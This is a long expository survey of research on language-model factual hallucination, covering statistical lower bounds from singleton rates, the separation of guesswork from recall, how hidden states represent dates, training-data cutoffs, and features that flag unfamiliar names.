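Asking for 25 items forces a model to continue, but the pattern remained when the researchers left out the number. From the smallest to the largest Pythia model, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The assistant version of Llama 3 70B was an exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but the items it did give were no more accurate.

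Instructing models to list only facts they were sure of didn't help, and nearly all the instruction-tuned models hallucinated more. A similar instruction had almost eliminated hallucination in SyntHal. The difference may be that SyntHal's prompts requested one fact and supplied the exact words for an "I don't know" answer, while Ivgi and colleagues left it to the models when to end a list. The two studies also used different models. All the models in Ivgi and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so the order of the behaviours is more likely to apply to current models than the percentages are.

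### Telling a lucky guess from recall

Pattern-based guesses are sometimes right because the patterns usually hold. Most people with Swedish-sounding names probably come from Sweden, so a model can correctly say that the author Astrid Lindgren was born there without knowing anything about her. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce tests for separating such answers from recall, and applies them to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

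One way to test for guesswork is to reword the question. The researchers classed an answer as a guess unless it was among the model's top three for at least five wordings. But an answer that passes may still be a guess, because a guess based on a name or a relation can stay the same across wordings. They collected 8,352 prompts about invented people for which GPT-2 XL gave an answer that passed this test, though the model could not have learned anything about those people.

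To count as recall, an answer therefore also had to be correct and concern a subject with enough Wikipedia page views that the model had probably learned the fact. The researchers excluded answers that overlapped with the subject's name, answers that the name suggested, and answers that the prompt's wording favoured regardless of the subject. For GPT-2 XL, this left 1,322 prompts about 191 facts.

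The name filter would exclude the answer that Jean Marais spoke French even if a model knew it. Saynova and colleagues also say that some doubtful cases got through the filters, and that they had no filter for cues in the names of things other than people. The popularity condition also rules out facts in the long tail from the start.

For an obscure person, comparing the model's answers for similar names is more useful. Suppose a model gives Bergen as the birthplace of Halvard Quenby. If it also gives Bergen for several newly invented Norwegian names, its answer about Quenby is no evidence of recall, even if it is correct. An answer that breaks the pattern is better evidence. If Quenby had been born in Buenos Aires and the model gave that answer to several wordings of the question, neither his name nor the fact that the question asks for a birthplace would easily explain it.

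Saynova and colleagues also looked for differences inside the network using causal tracing, which restores one hidden state at a time. For recalled facts, importance peaked clearly in the middle MLPs at the subject's last token. For guesses, the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most, and for answers based on cues, no single position stood out. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of a recalled answer by up to 80% and that of a guess by about 40%, but had little effect on answers based on cues.

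This matters for the standard account of recall, because much of the evidence for it comes from 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Saynova and colleagues found that 510 of these answers probably relied on cues, and that 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have learned the facts. When they traced a mixture in which only a third of the answers were recalled, they still found the usual peak in the middle MLPs. The peak does seem to be a sign of recall, but it can appear in an average even when many of the answers were not recalled.

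A small classifier trained on the tracing results distinguished recall, cue-based answers, guesswork and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. However, all the cue-based examples were about invented people and all the recalled ones were about fairly popular real subjects, so the classifier may partly be detecting whether the name is familiar to the model.

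## A statistical lower limit on errors about facts seen once

Halvard Quenby's name narrows the choice of birthplaces but gives no clue to his birthday. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call facts like his birthday arbitrary, meaning that a model can't infer them from other facts and can learn them only if its training text states them. They prove that a base model that predicts text well must state some arbitrary facts wrongly, even if its training text contains no errors. The share it gets wrong depends on how many facts the training text left out, which can be estimated from the text itself.

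### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate gives a chance of 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, that the next birthday statement will concern someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. The estimate originated with Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

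This is because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 can be treated as the next one to arrive. For 200 of the 1,000, the other 999 statements don't mention that person's birthday, so the statement would have given new information.

This share is the singleton rate. If the other 800 statements all concerned the same 100 celebrities, two thirds of the people would be singletons, but the rate would still be 20% because it counts statements rather than people.

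The estimate is very accurate for large collections. For a million statements, a bound that Kalai and colleagues use guarantees with 99% confidence that the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the true value. For 1,000 statements, the guaranteed margin is almost 19 points, though the typical error is much smaller. The guarantee assumes that the statements are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and web text does not meet that assumption.

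Some facts appear only once, even in a collection as large as the web. Kalai and Vempala give the example of unremarkable details in posts and public meeting notes, and note that developers try to remove duplicate pages. They add that in power-law data, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

### Why a good predictor produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor should give them a fair amount of probability, as a phone keyboard does when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a model uses the same probabilities to write such sentences, it will combine people, foods and restaurants, and almost none of the meals it describes will have happened.

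The proof depends on calibration, which Kalai and Vempala define by grouping statements according to the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if each group's total probability matches its share of real text. In the birthday example, about 20% of new statements concern people missing from the training text. A model that only repeated its training statements would give them a total probability of 100%, although they account for only 80% of new text. To be calibrated, it would have to move the other 20 percentage points to statements that aren't in the training text. The training text doesn't indicate which of these are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false, so nearly all of the 20 points go to false statements.

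The hallucination rate, here the share of generated statements that are false, is therefore at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration and two other terms. One of these terms is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the training set is large. *Innovation* (2026) separates two claims in this result, that a calibrated model must produce some falsehoods and that the rate at which it produces them is close to the probability of the facts it never saw.

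To simplify, the proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that every fact in the training text is true, and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. It also assumes that the model generates text without being asked a question.

The errors in this argument concern facts that the model never saw. The facts seen once serve only to estimate how many facts it never saw, and the proof holds even if the model perfectly remembers every fact it saw once. Real models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention, as the OLMo experiments showed, so their error rate could be well above the lower limit.

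### From judging answers to generating them

Kalai and colleagues later derived the same limit with a more general method that covers questions and "I don't know" answers. They start from a simpler task, judging whether a proposed answer is valid. Half of the test cases are valid answers from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used for this task by accepting an answer if the model gives it a probability above a threshold and rejecting it otherwise. For birthdays, the threshold is 1/364, one divided by the number of wrong dates.

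Their first theorem relates the model's error rate as a writer, $\text{err}$, to its error rate as a judge, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is-It-Valid"):

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of valid responses to a question $c$, $E_c$ is the set of wrong ones, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold.

The factor of two arises because wrong answers make up only half of the judge's test. If the judge accepts a wrong date, the model gives that date a probability above 1/364, so it generates the date more than 1/364 of the time. The same date makes up only 1/728 of the test cases for that question. The model therefore makes this error at least twice as often when writing as when judging.

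The judge can also reject a right answer. A calibrated model gives the answers below the threshold the same total probability that they have in real text. But each right answer among them gets a probability of at most 1/364, so almost all of that total must go to wrong answers. Right answers, like wrong ones, make up half of the test, which again gives a factor of two.

For a person whose birthday the model never saw, the judge can do no better than chance. If it accepts 30% of all dates, it will accept about 30% of the wrong answers and reject the right one 70% of the time. These two error rates average 50%, as they would at any other acceptance rate. If 20% of the statements are about such people, the judge is wrong in at least about 10% of test cases, and the model must be wrong in about 20% of its answers.

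The singleton bound makes this precise. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the base model's responses that are wrong, when questions come up as often as they do in the training text.
- $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. Responses of "I don't know" don't count as answers.
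- $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.
- $N$ is the number of training examples.
- $\delta$ is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training distribution does.

The bound holds for any training algorithm, but only when each question has one correct answer, picked at random from equally likely options and independently of every other question. There must also be only one way to write each answer, and the training text must contain only correct answers and "I don't know".

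The term with $N$ weakens the limit considerably unless the collection is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, 1,000 birthday statements guarantee no minimum error rate, because the term is larger than 1. A million statements guarantee an error rate of at least about 8%, and 100 million guarantee about 18%. The singleton rate is therefore a good approximation of the minimum error rate only for very large collections. For those collections, the minimum can't be much higher than the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate plus $13/\sqrt{N}$. This model abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise gives the memorised answer for anyone whose birthday it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else.

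The 20% is an average over famous and obscure people. In this idealised model, all the errors fall on unseen people, and a specific date given for one of them is wrong 364 times out of 365. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the web mentions them would see an error rate far above 20%.

The bound is informative only if base models are reasonably well calibrated, which the training objective encourages. If a model gives too much total probability to the answers above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same small factor would lower its training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so training tends to push $\delta$ towards zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

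Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which looked like the random picks of this idealised model. The test illustrates the kind of error involved but doesn't measure the bound. Three attempts are too few to show that DeepSeek-V3 was choosing evenly among all dates. It is also an assistant that has been through post-training, while the theorem covers base models, and nobody outside the company knows how often its training text gives Kalai's birthday.

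### What escapes the limit

A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a false birthday, and neither does a program that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise abstains. Kalai and colleagues give both examples to show that hallucination is inevitable only for base models that match the distribution of text. The theorem implies that a model without errors must be badly calibrated in this sense, since it abstains far more often than human writers do. This can be a good thing in an assistant. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Whether post-training teaches a model to abstain depends partly on whether its tests reward guessing.

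Facts that follow a rule are also outside the bound. A model that has learned how numbers work can judge that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. It may still make mistakes, but for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. V3's error came from being poorly suited to the task rather than from a gap in the training text.

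Many facts about people lie between these extremes. Where a name hints at the answer, as it does for nationality, the lower limit on errors is smaller than the singleton rate would imply. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that if many people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and would hallucinate less often.

The bound also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. When Kalai and Vempala wrote, people often complained that models invented book and article titles. But most real publications appear several times online, on authors' pages and in indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited model capacity.

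### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the singleton rate directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training fact was a list of six items from a film database: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 of these lists and controlled how often the same list recurred.

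As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of lists that were false rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so the hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate without violating the lower bound.

The trend agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the proposed cause. With the sample size fixed, a higher singleton rate also means more distinct films to learn. A bigram model predicts each word from only the one before it, so once it reaches "drama" it no longer uses the film's title and can easily attach the wrong year. More distinct films would lead to more of these errors even if the training data contained every fact.

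Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, from the T5 and GPT-2 families, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower rates again hallucinated less, and they also learned faster. Because these models are tiny by current standards and fine-tuning differs from pretraining, the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a commercial model.

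The researchers also tested the calibration part of the bound by deliberately making models less calibrated. They repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning, with the singleton rate at about 28%. The hallucination rate of the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, repetition at the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

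This intervention works by making a model more likely to write about the repeated facts. That helps when the subject is left open, which is how Miao and Kearns measured hallucination. It is much less useful when someone asks about a particular person. On questions about specific attributes, the T5 model's accuracy stayed roughly the same after the intervention, while a model trained normally kept improving.

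### Whether enough data would remove the errors

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, respond to a different argument for inevitability. Earlier work in computability theory had shown that, for some possible set of correct answers, every language model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki and colleagues accept this but prove that the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability if people hardly ever type them. They conclude that when hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

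They place Kalai and Vempala's result outside their scope, describing it as a case where the training data and the real world follow different distributions. That isn't quite right, because Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the real distribution, and the gap arises only because the sample is finite. The two results are compatible. If the number of facts is fixed and the sample keeps growing, all the facts eventually appear in it and the singleton rate falls to zero. For facts in the long tail, though, "enough data" may be impossible to get, because new people and events keep appearing and some facts never appear in any training text.

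### Errors caused by limited memory

The singleton bound assumes that a model retains everything it has seen. Two papers from 2026 drop this assumption and analyze models with too little memory to store all their facts exactly.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider $N$ questions, each with $K$ equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of them and can keep $B$ bits of information. If $s = M/N$ is the share of questions whose answers it has seen, its average error over all $N$ questions, $\mathcal{E}$, satisfies

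$$\mathcal{E} \ge s\,\delta^\star(B/M) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The second term, for guesses about unseen facts, is familiar, but the first is new. The function $\delta^\star$ (unrelated to the miscalibration $\delta$ above) gives the lowest possible error on seen facts when each gets $B/M$ bits.

A fact with ten possible answers takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits to store exactly, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts. If the learner has to store 96 facts in the same space, the formula gives an error rate of at least 26% on facts it has seen. Storing 48 facts perfectly and guessing the rest would be worse, with 45% errors. When memory is scarce in this setting, the learner therefore does best by storing every fact somewhat unreliably, which means it can make errors on any of them.

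Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on random pairs of names and labels, training only a small set of added weights. With the number of added weights fixed, errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts grew. Adding more weights delayed the rise. The number of added weights is only a rough stand-in for memory in bits, and the experiment doesn't show how full a pretrained model's memory is.

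Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, address whether a model can avoid errors by abstaining. They assume a closed world, in which the model has seen every fact and only has to recognise those facts and reject everything else. The argument from missing facts does not apply here, because there are no unseen truths to guess at.

Recognition also takes memory. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure that programmers use to check whether an item is on a list, never misses an item that is there but wrongly accepts some that aren't. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements, the memory needed per fact is

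$$\text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how different two distributions are, in this case the distributions of the model's confidence scores on facts ($\mu_K$) and on non-facts ($\mu_N$). If a model accepts every fact and a share $\varepsilon$ of non-facts, the divergence is $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. Accepting only 1% of non-facts therefore requires 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that share requires one more bit.

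Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so a model that accepted even 1% of them would accept three or four wrong dates per person. Reducing that to one wrong date takes about 8.5 bits per person, which is as much as storing the birthday itself.

Guo and Li show that when a model is short of memory, the best strategy under the logarithmic penalty standard in training is to give high confidence to every fact and zero confidence to most non-facts, but to give the remaining non-facts the same high confidence as the facts. This is better than forgetting some facts or being unsure about all of them, but it means the model's confidence can't distinguish those falsehoods from what it knows. Small transformers trained on random strings tended to follow this strategy, as did larger models fine-tuned on invented ID numbers and real ISBNs (book identification numbers).

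A model can avoid the singleton bound by abstaining, but with limited memory it can't always tell when to abstain. Requiring more confidence before it answers would reduce hallucinations, but it would also make the model decline more questions it could have answered correctly.

How much this matters for large models depends on how much of their capacity is available for rare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store far more facts than English Wikipedia contains. Guo and Li reply that the capacity available for arbitrary facts may be much smaller than the total, because training discourages pure memorisation and prioritises grammar and reasoning, which reduce prediction error more. Nobody has yet measured this capacity in a commercial model. Search avoids the problem because the facts can stay in outside documents.

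## Why dates and numbers are easy to get wrong

Halvard Quenby's name helps a model guess his country of birth much more than his date of birth. The table compares the odds of guessing each correctly for a model that has learned nothing else about him. It assumes, for illustration, that nine in ten people with names like his were born in Norway, and that he was equally likely to be born on any day of the twentieth century.

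| Question about Quenby | Possible answers | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | One much likelier than the rest | 90% |
| Decade of birth | 10 | 10% |
| Year of birth | 100 | 1% |
| Day and month of birth | 365 | 0.3% |
| Full date of birth | 36,525 | 0.003% |

Even with a clue to his era, his full date of birth would be hard to guess. A clue that narrowed his birth to a span of 30 years would give a one in three chance of guessing the decade, a one in 30 chance of guessing the year, and about a one in 11,000 chance of guessing the full date.

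Dates also leave little room for near misses. A grader would probably accept either "botanist" or "plant scientist" as Quenby's profession, but would mark 1932 wrong if he was born in 1931. A full date is correct only if the day, month and year are all right. If a model gets each part right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 73% of its full dates are correct. The same applies to exact populations, prices and scores.

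### Approximate dates in the hidden states

For fairly well-known subjects, models do much better than these odds, because their hidden states contain approximate dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names through Llama 2 models and saved the hidden state $a$ at each name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe, which predicts a year $\hat{y}$ from the hidden state using one set of weights $w$ for all names:

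$$\hat{y} = a \cdot w$$

The probes were tested on names not used to fit them. The score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the true dates that the probes' predictions account for.

| What the probe predicted | Period | $R^2$, 7 billion weights | $R^2$, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death years of historical figures | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
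| Dates of *New York Times* headlines | 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones on the largest model. Asking for the date before giving the name also made little difference. This fits the account of recall in which early layers add information to a name regardless of the question.

A high $R^2$ still allows large errors. If the true dates have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error of the predictions is about

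$$\sigma\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

If the songs, films and books were spread evenly over the 70 years, $\sigma$ would be about 20 years, and an $R^2$ of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years. If $\sigma$ were 300 years for the historical figures, an $R^2$ of 0.835 would mean a typical error of about 120 years.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the hidden states might only label each subject with a period, such as "eighteenth century", leaving the probe to learn the order of the periods. They fitted probes without the subjects from one century or decade, then tested the probes on those subjects. They measured how often another subject's prediction fell closer to the true date than the subject's own prediction did, which would be 50% by chance. In the largest model, leaving out a century raised this figure from 11.5% to 11.9% for historical figures, and leaving out a decade raised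 it from 10.5% to 12.2% for songs, films and books. So the hidden states probably do place subjects in order of time, though smaller or overlapping period labels could produce a similar result. When the researchers compressed the hidden states, the probes needed fewer dimensions to recover the order of the dates than to recover the dates themselves.

These results may not hold for obscure subjects, because the researchers tried to filter them out. In a parallel test on locations, the largest model scored 0.911 for places around the world but only 0.359 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure, though locating a school within one city also takes more precision. Some of the probes' success may also come from pattern-based guesses. For example, "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval, and the model could estimate when "Stephen King's It" came out from the period when King was writing.

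A probe can show that a hidden state contains a date, but not that the model uses that date to answer. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) tested this in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* by changing hidden states along a "birth year" direction. The model's answer for the birth year of Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, moved to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. They found such directions for several numeric properties in every model they examined. The encoding is monotonic, meaning that a larger shift gives a later year, but equal shifts don't necessarily add the same number of years.

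A direction that predicts birth years well doesn't always change the answer in this way. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that don't change the answer this way. Hidden states also contain information about numbers other than dates. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used linear probes to estimate economic statistics, and argues that hidden states contain more information about these statistics than the models' answers do.

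### Why the decade can be right and the year wrong

A model may have only an approximate date for a subject but still have to write an exact year. Llama 2 writes years one digit at a time. After "was born in 19", the next token gives the decade, and *Pretty Linear Liars* summarises the model's probabilities for the ten possible digits as an expected decade:

$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \sum_d d \cdot P(d)$$

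Suppose a model has written the "19" of a year and gives probabilities of 20% to "4", 60% to "5" and 20% to "6" for the next digit. It will most likely write "195". It must then choose a last digit, even if its information about the person hardly favours one year of the 1950s over another.

If a model's errors in estimating birth years are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, it will give the right decade about 61% of the time but the right year only about 8% of the time. Some small errors still put the answer in the wrong decade, such as giving 1961 for someone born in 1959.

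A model may infer an approximate date from related facts. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) examined properties such as years of birth, death and starting work. It found correlations between numerical properties in Wikidata and suggests that training text may contain similar ones. A model that has learned only that Quenby published his first paper in 1958 could reasonably place his birth around 1930, and the year it gave would look as definite as one it had recalled.

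### Accuracy when coarser answers count

Most tests give no credit for a correct decade or year when the question asks for a full date. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives an example. When asked for the birthday of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, ChatGPT answered 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958 in separate attempts. The year was right each time, so "1958" would have been a correct answer, and the model's confidence in it seemed fairly high.

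To measure how much such scoring misses, they built a set of 12,452 questions with correct answers at several levels of detail. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, for example, the answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A second score, informativeness, rewards detail. If the most specific level that the answer matches is number $i$, counting from the most detailed, the score is

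$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for vagueness. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the three answers would score 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

The researchers tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. The larger one gave the most specific correct answer to 49.5% of questions and a correct but less specific answer to another 5.6%. Accepting less specific answers therefore made little difference by itself, because the model seldom gave them.

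They then changed how the models answered by sampling several answers and asking a model for the most specific statement that agrees with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing useful in common. The three dates for Bils would become "1958", and the three scattered birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai should become "I don't know".

With the smaller PaLM 2, this method reduced wrong answers from 50% to around 36%. Allowing the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of questions, compared with 7% under the new method. The new method also raised the share of correct but vague answers from about 5% to 20%. By subtraction, the share of fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so the method probably replaced some correct details with vaguer answers.

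Yona and colleagues also measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. With the new method, the larger model's accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, but its accuracy stopped falling when a correct answer at any level of detail counted. They conclude that the model still knows something about rare subjects, but in less detail.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge, though, that some of the coarse answers may be guesses based on names. None of the 16 kinds of question they scored asks for a date, so their figures don't show how much coarser answers would improve accuracy on dates. A correct decade for an obscure person would be better evidence of partial knowledge than a correct country, since a decade is usually harder to guess from a name.

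### Error rates by type of answer

Models seem to make more mistakes with numbers and dates than with other details. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared types of detail in texts that models had written about real subjects. The English texts were biographies from an earlier study. The Chinese texts described 90 Wikipedia subjects, split equally among little-viewed, moderately viewed and popular pages.

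The analysis split each text into short factual statements and checked them against Wikipedia. A program then picked out the names, places, dates and numbers in every statement. The hallucination rate for each type was the share of its items that appeared in false statements. Numbers and dates had the highest rates, and the rates for people and human-made objects were also fairly high.

This measure can count a correct detail as an error. If a model writes that Quenby moved to Bergen in 1931, and he actually moved there in 1932, both "Bergen" and "1931" count as hallucinated. The same happens if he actually moved to Oslo in 1931. The analysis also doesn't compare dates with other details of equal obscurity, so the ranking is consistent with the odds of guessing each kind of detail correctly but doesn't isolate their effect. Qiu and colleagues used the analysis to design HaluText, the part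 of their benchmark that tests whether models can spot errors in a passage. The researchers planted those errors, for instance by changing a song's year from 1941 to 1942, so HaluText scores don't show how often models get dates wrong in their own writing.

Tests with invented subjects seem to suggest the opposite. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked models about terms and entities that don't exist, including what they meant and when and where they originated. The table gives five of the models' hallucination rates, which it defines as the share of replies that did not abstain.

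| Model | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Entities: meaning | Entities: date | Entities: place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 32.1% | 47.8% | 20.1% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.3% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 67.0% | 43.1% | 66.8% | 48.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.0% | 2.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |

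Models usually fabricated answers less often when asked about dates than when asked about meaning. Most exceptions involved invented entities, such as events and creative works. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, answered date questions about entities more often than meaning questions. The difference between dates and places was more consistent. For entities, all 15 models with published figures fabricated answers less often about dates than about places.

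Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question allows a wider range of plausible answers, as questions about meaning do. The words in an invented term also suggest its meaning. "Levamisole dermatitis", one of their examples, combines the name of a drug with the word for skin inflammation, so a model can define it as a skin reaction to the drug, but nothing in the term suggests a year.

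The scoring may also lower the rate for dates, because a reply that a concept has no particular date counts as an abstention even if it assumes the concept exists. The invented subjects didn't include people, so the test provides no evidence about birthdays.

The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Qiu and colleagues counted errors among the details that models wrote, while Jung and Gonen counted how often models gave an answer. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about birth dates and 100 about nationalities, all for people it has learned nothing about. It answers 20 of the date questions and gets them all wrong. It answers 80 of the nationality questions and guesses 60 correctly. The model gives dates much less often than nationalities, but 100% of its dates are wrong, compared with 25% of its nationalities.

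The form of the request probably matters too. A direct question about a date gives the model an obvious point at which to abstain. But when the model is writing a biography, a date is one detail among many, and the model may already be partway through a sentence that needs one.

### Facts that change and recent events

A person's birth date is the same on every accurate page, so each additional copy helps a model learn it. But a town's population changes, and pages with old figures stay online. The training text may then contain several figures, and the most common one may be out of date.

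Developers usually report a cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting training text. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues compared reported cutoffs with what they call effective cutoffs, the dates of the versions of a source that a model matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, so they took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

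Some models matched their reported dates. Pythia and GPT-J trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, which the developers included three times. Their perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from around that month. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training text dated from before 2023.

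Cheng and colleagues trace the mismatch to two causes. Web crawls contain many old pages, so a crawl from 2023 can include Wikipedia text from 2016. Programs for removing duplicates also miss many copies that differ only slightly, such as in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of one model, FalconRW, removed Wikipedia's own site from its training text, but the model still best matched versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other sites had copied them.

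The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have improved how they select text. But a later cutoff doesn't by itself remove older pages, and people will have had little time to write about a recent change. Suppose a company's chief executive held the post for ten years, and a successor took over six months before the cutoff. If pages about the company appeared at a steady rate, those naming the former chief executive would outnumber those naming the new one by 20 to 1. In Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, ratios of about this size often led models to give the more common answer instead of the correct one.

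An event from the last weeks before a cutoff may have no older answer to confuse it with, but it can still be rare in the training text, even if it later becomes famous. News also has a different effective cutoff from Wikipedia in some models. When Cheng and colleagues tested LLaMA on *New York Times* articles, its perplexity began to rise in early 2020, around the end of its web crawls. Its Wikipedia copy was from August 2022, but it best matched Wikipedia versions from between 2017 and 2020. A user therefore can't judge from a single reported cutoff how current the model's answer will be about a town's population or a company's chief executive.

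## How a model detects an unfamiliar name

An assistant that doesn't know where Halvard Quenby was born can decline to answer, but only if something in the network signals that the fact is missing. Researchers have found such signals in the hidden states of several models. These signals mostly depend on whether the model recognises the name, so they can be wrong when it recognises the name but doesn't know the fact.

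### Features that respond to known and unknown names

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network with a long list of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, many more than the hidden state has dimensions. It learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ from a few of them:

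$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, and $a_j(x)$ is the strength of direction $j$. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the number of strengths above zero, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The few directions with strengths above zero often correspond to something a person can name. Researchers call these directions features.

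In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate known from unknown names. They used ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for several attributes of each, such as a film's director or a player's birthplace. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. This sorting probably contains some errors, since a model can correctly guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know.

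They then gave each feature a separation score,

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown entities for which the feature was active at the name's last token. A feature active for 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The same calculation with the signs reversed finds features for unknown entities. To find features that worked for every kind of entity, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four kinds.

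The best features of both types were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top "unknown" feature was active on the false names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" (given as a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (given as a Beatles song). The top "known" feature was active on the real versions. Since the false names share most of their words with the real ones, the features seem to respond to the whole name and not just to rare words in it.

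A token's predictability alone can't explain when these features are active. This needed checking because the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activity and the probability the model had given each token, although tokens that activated the "unknown" feature did tend to be less predictable.

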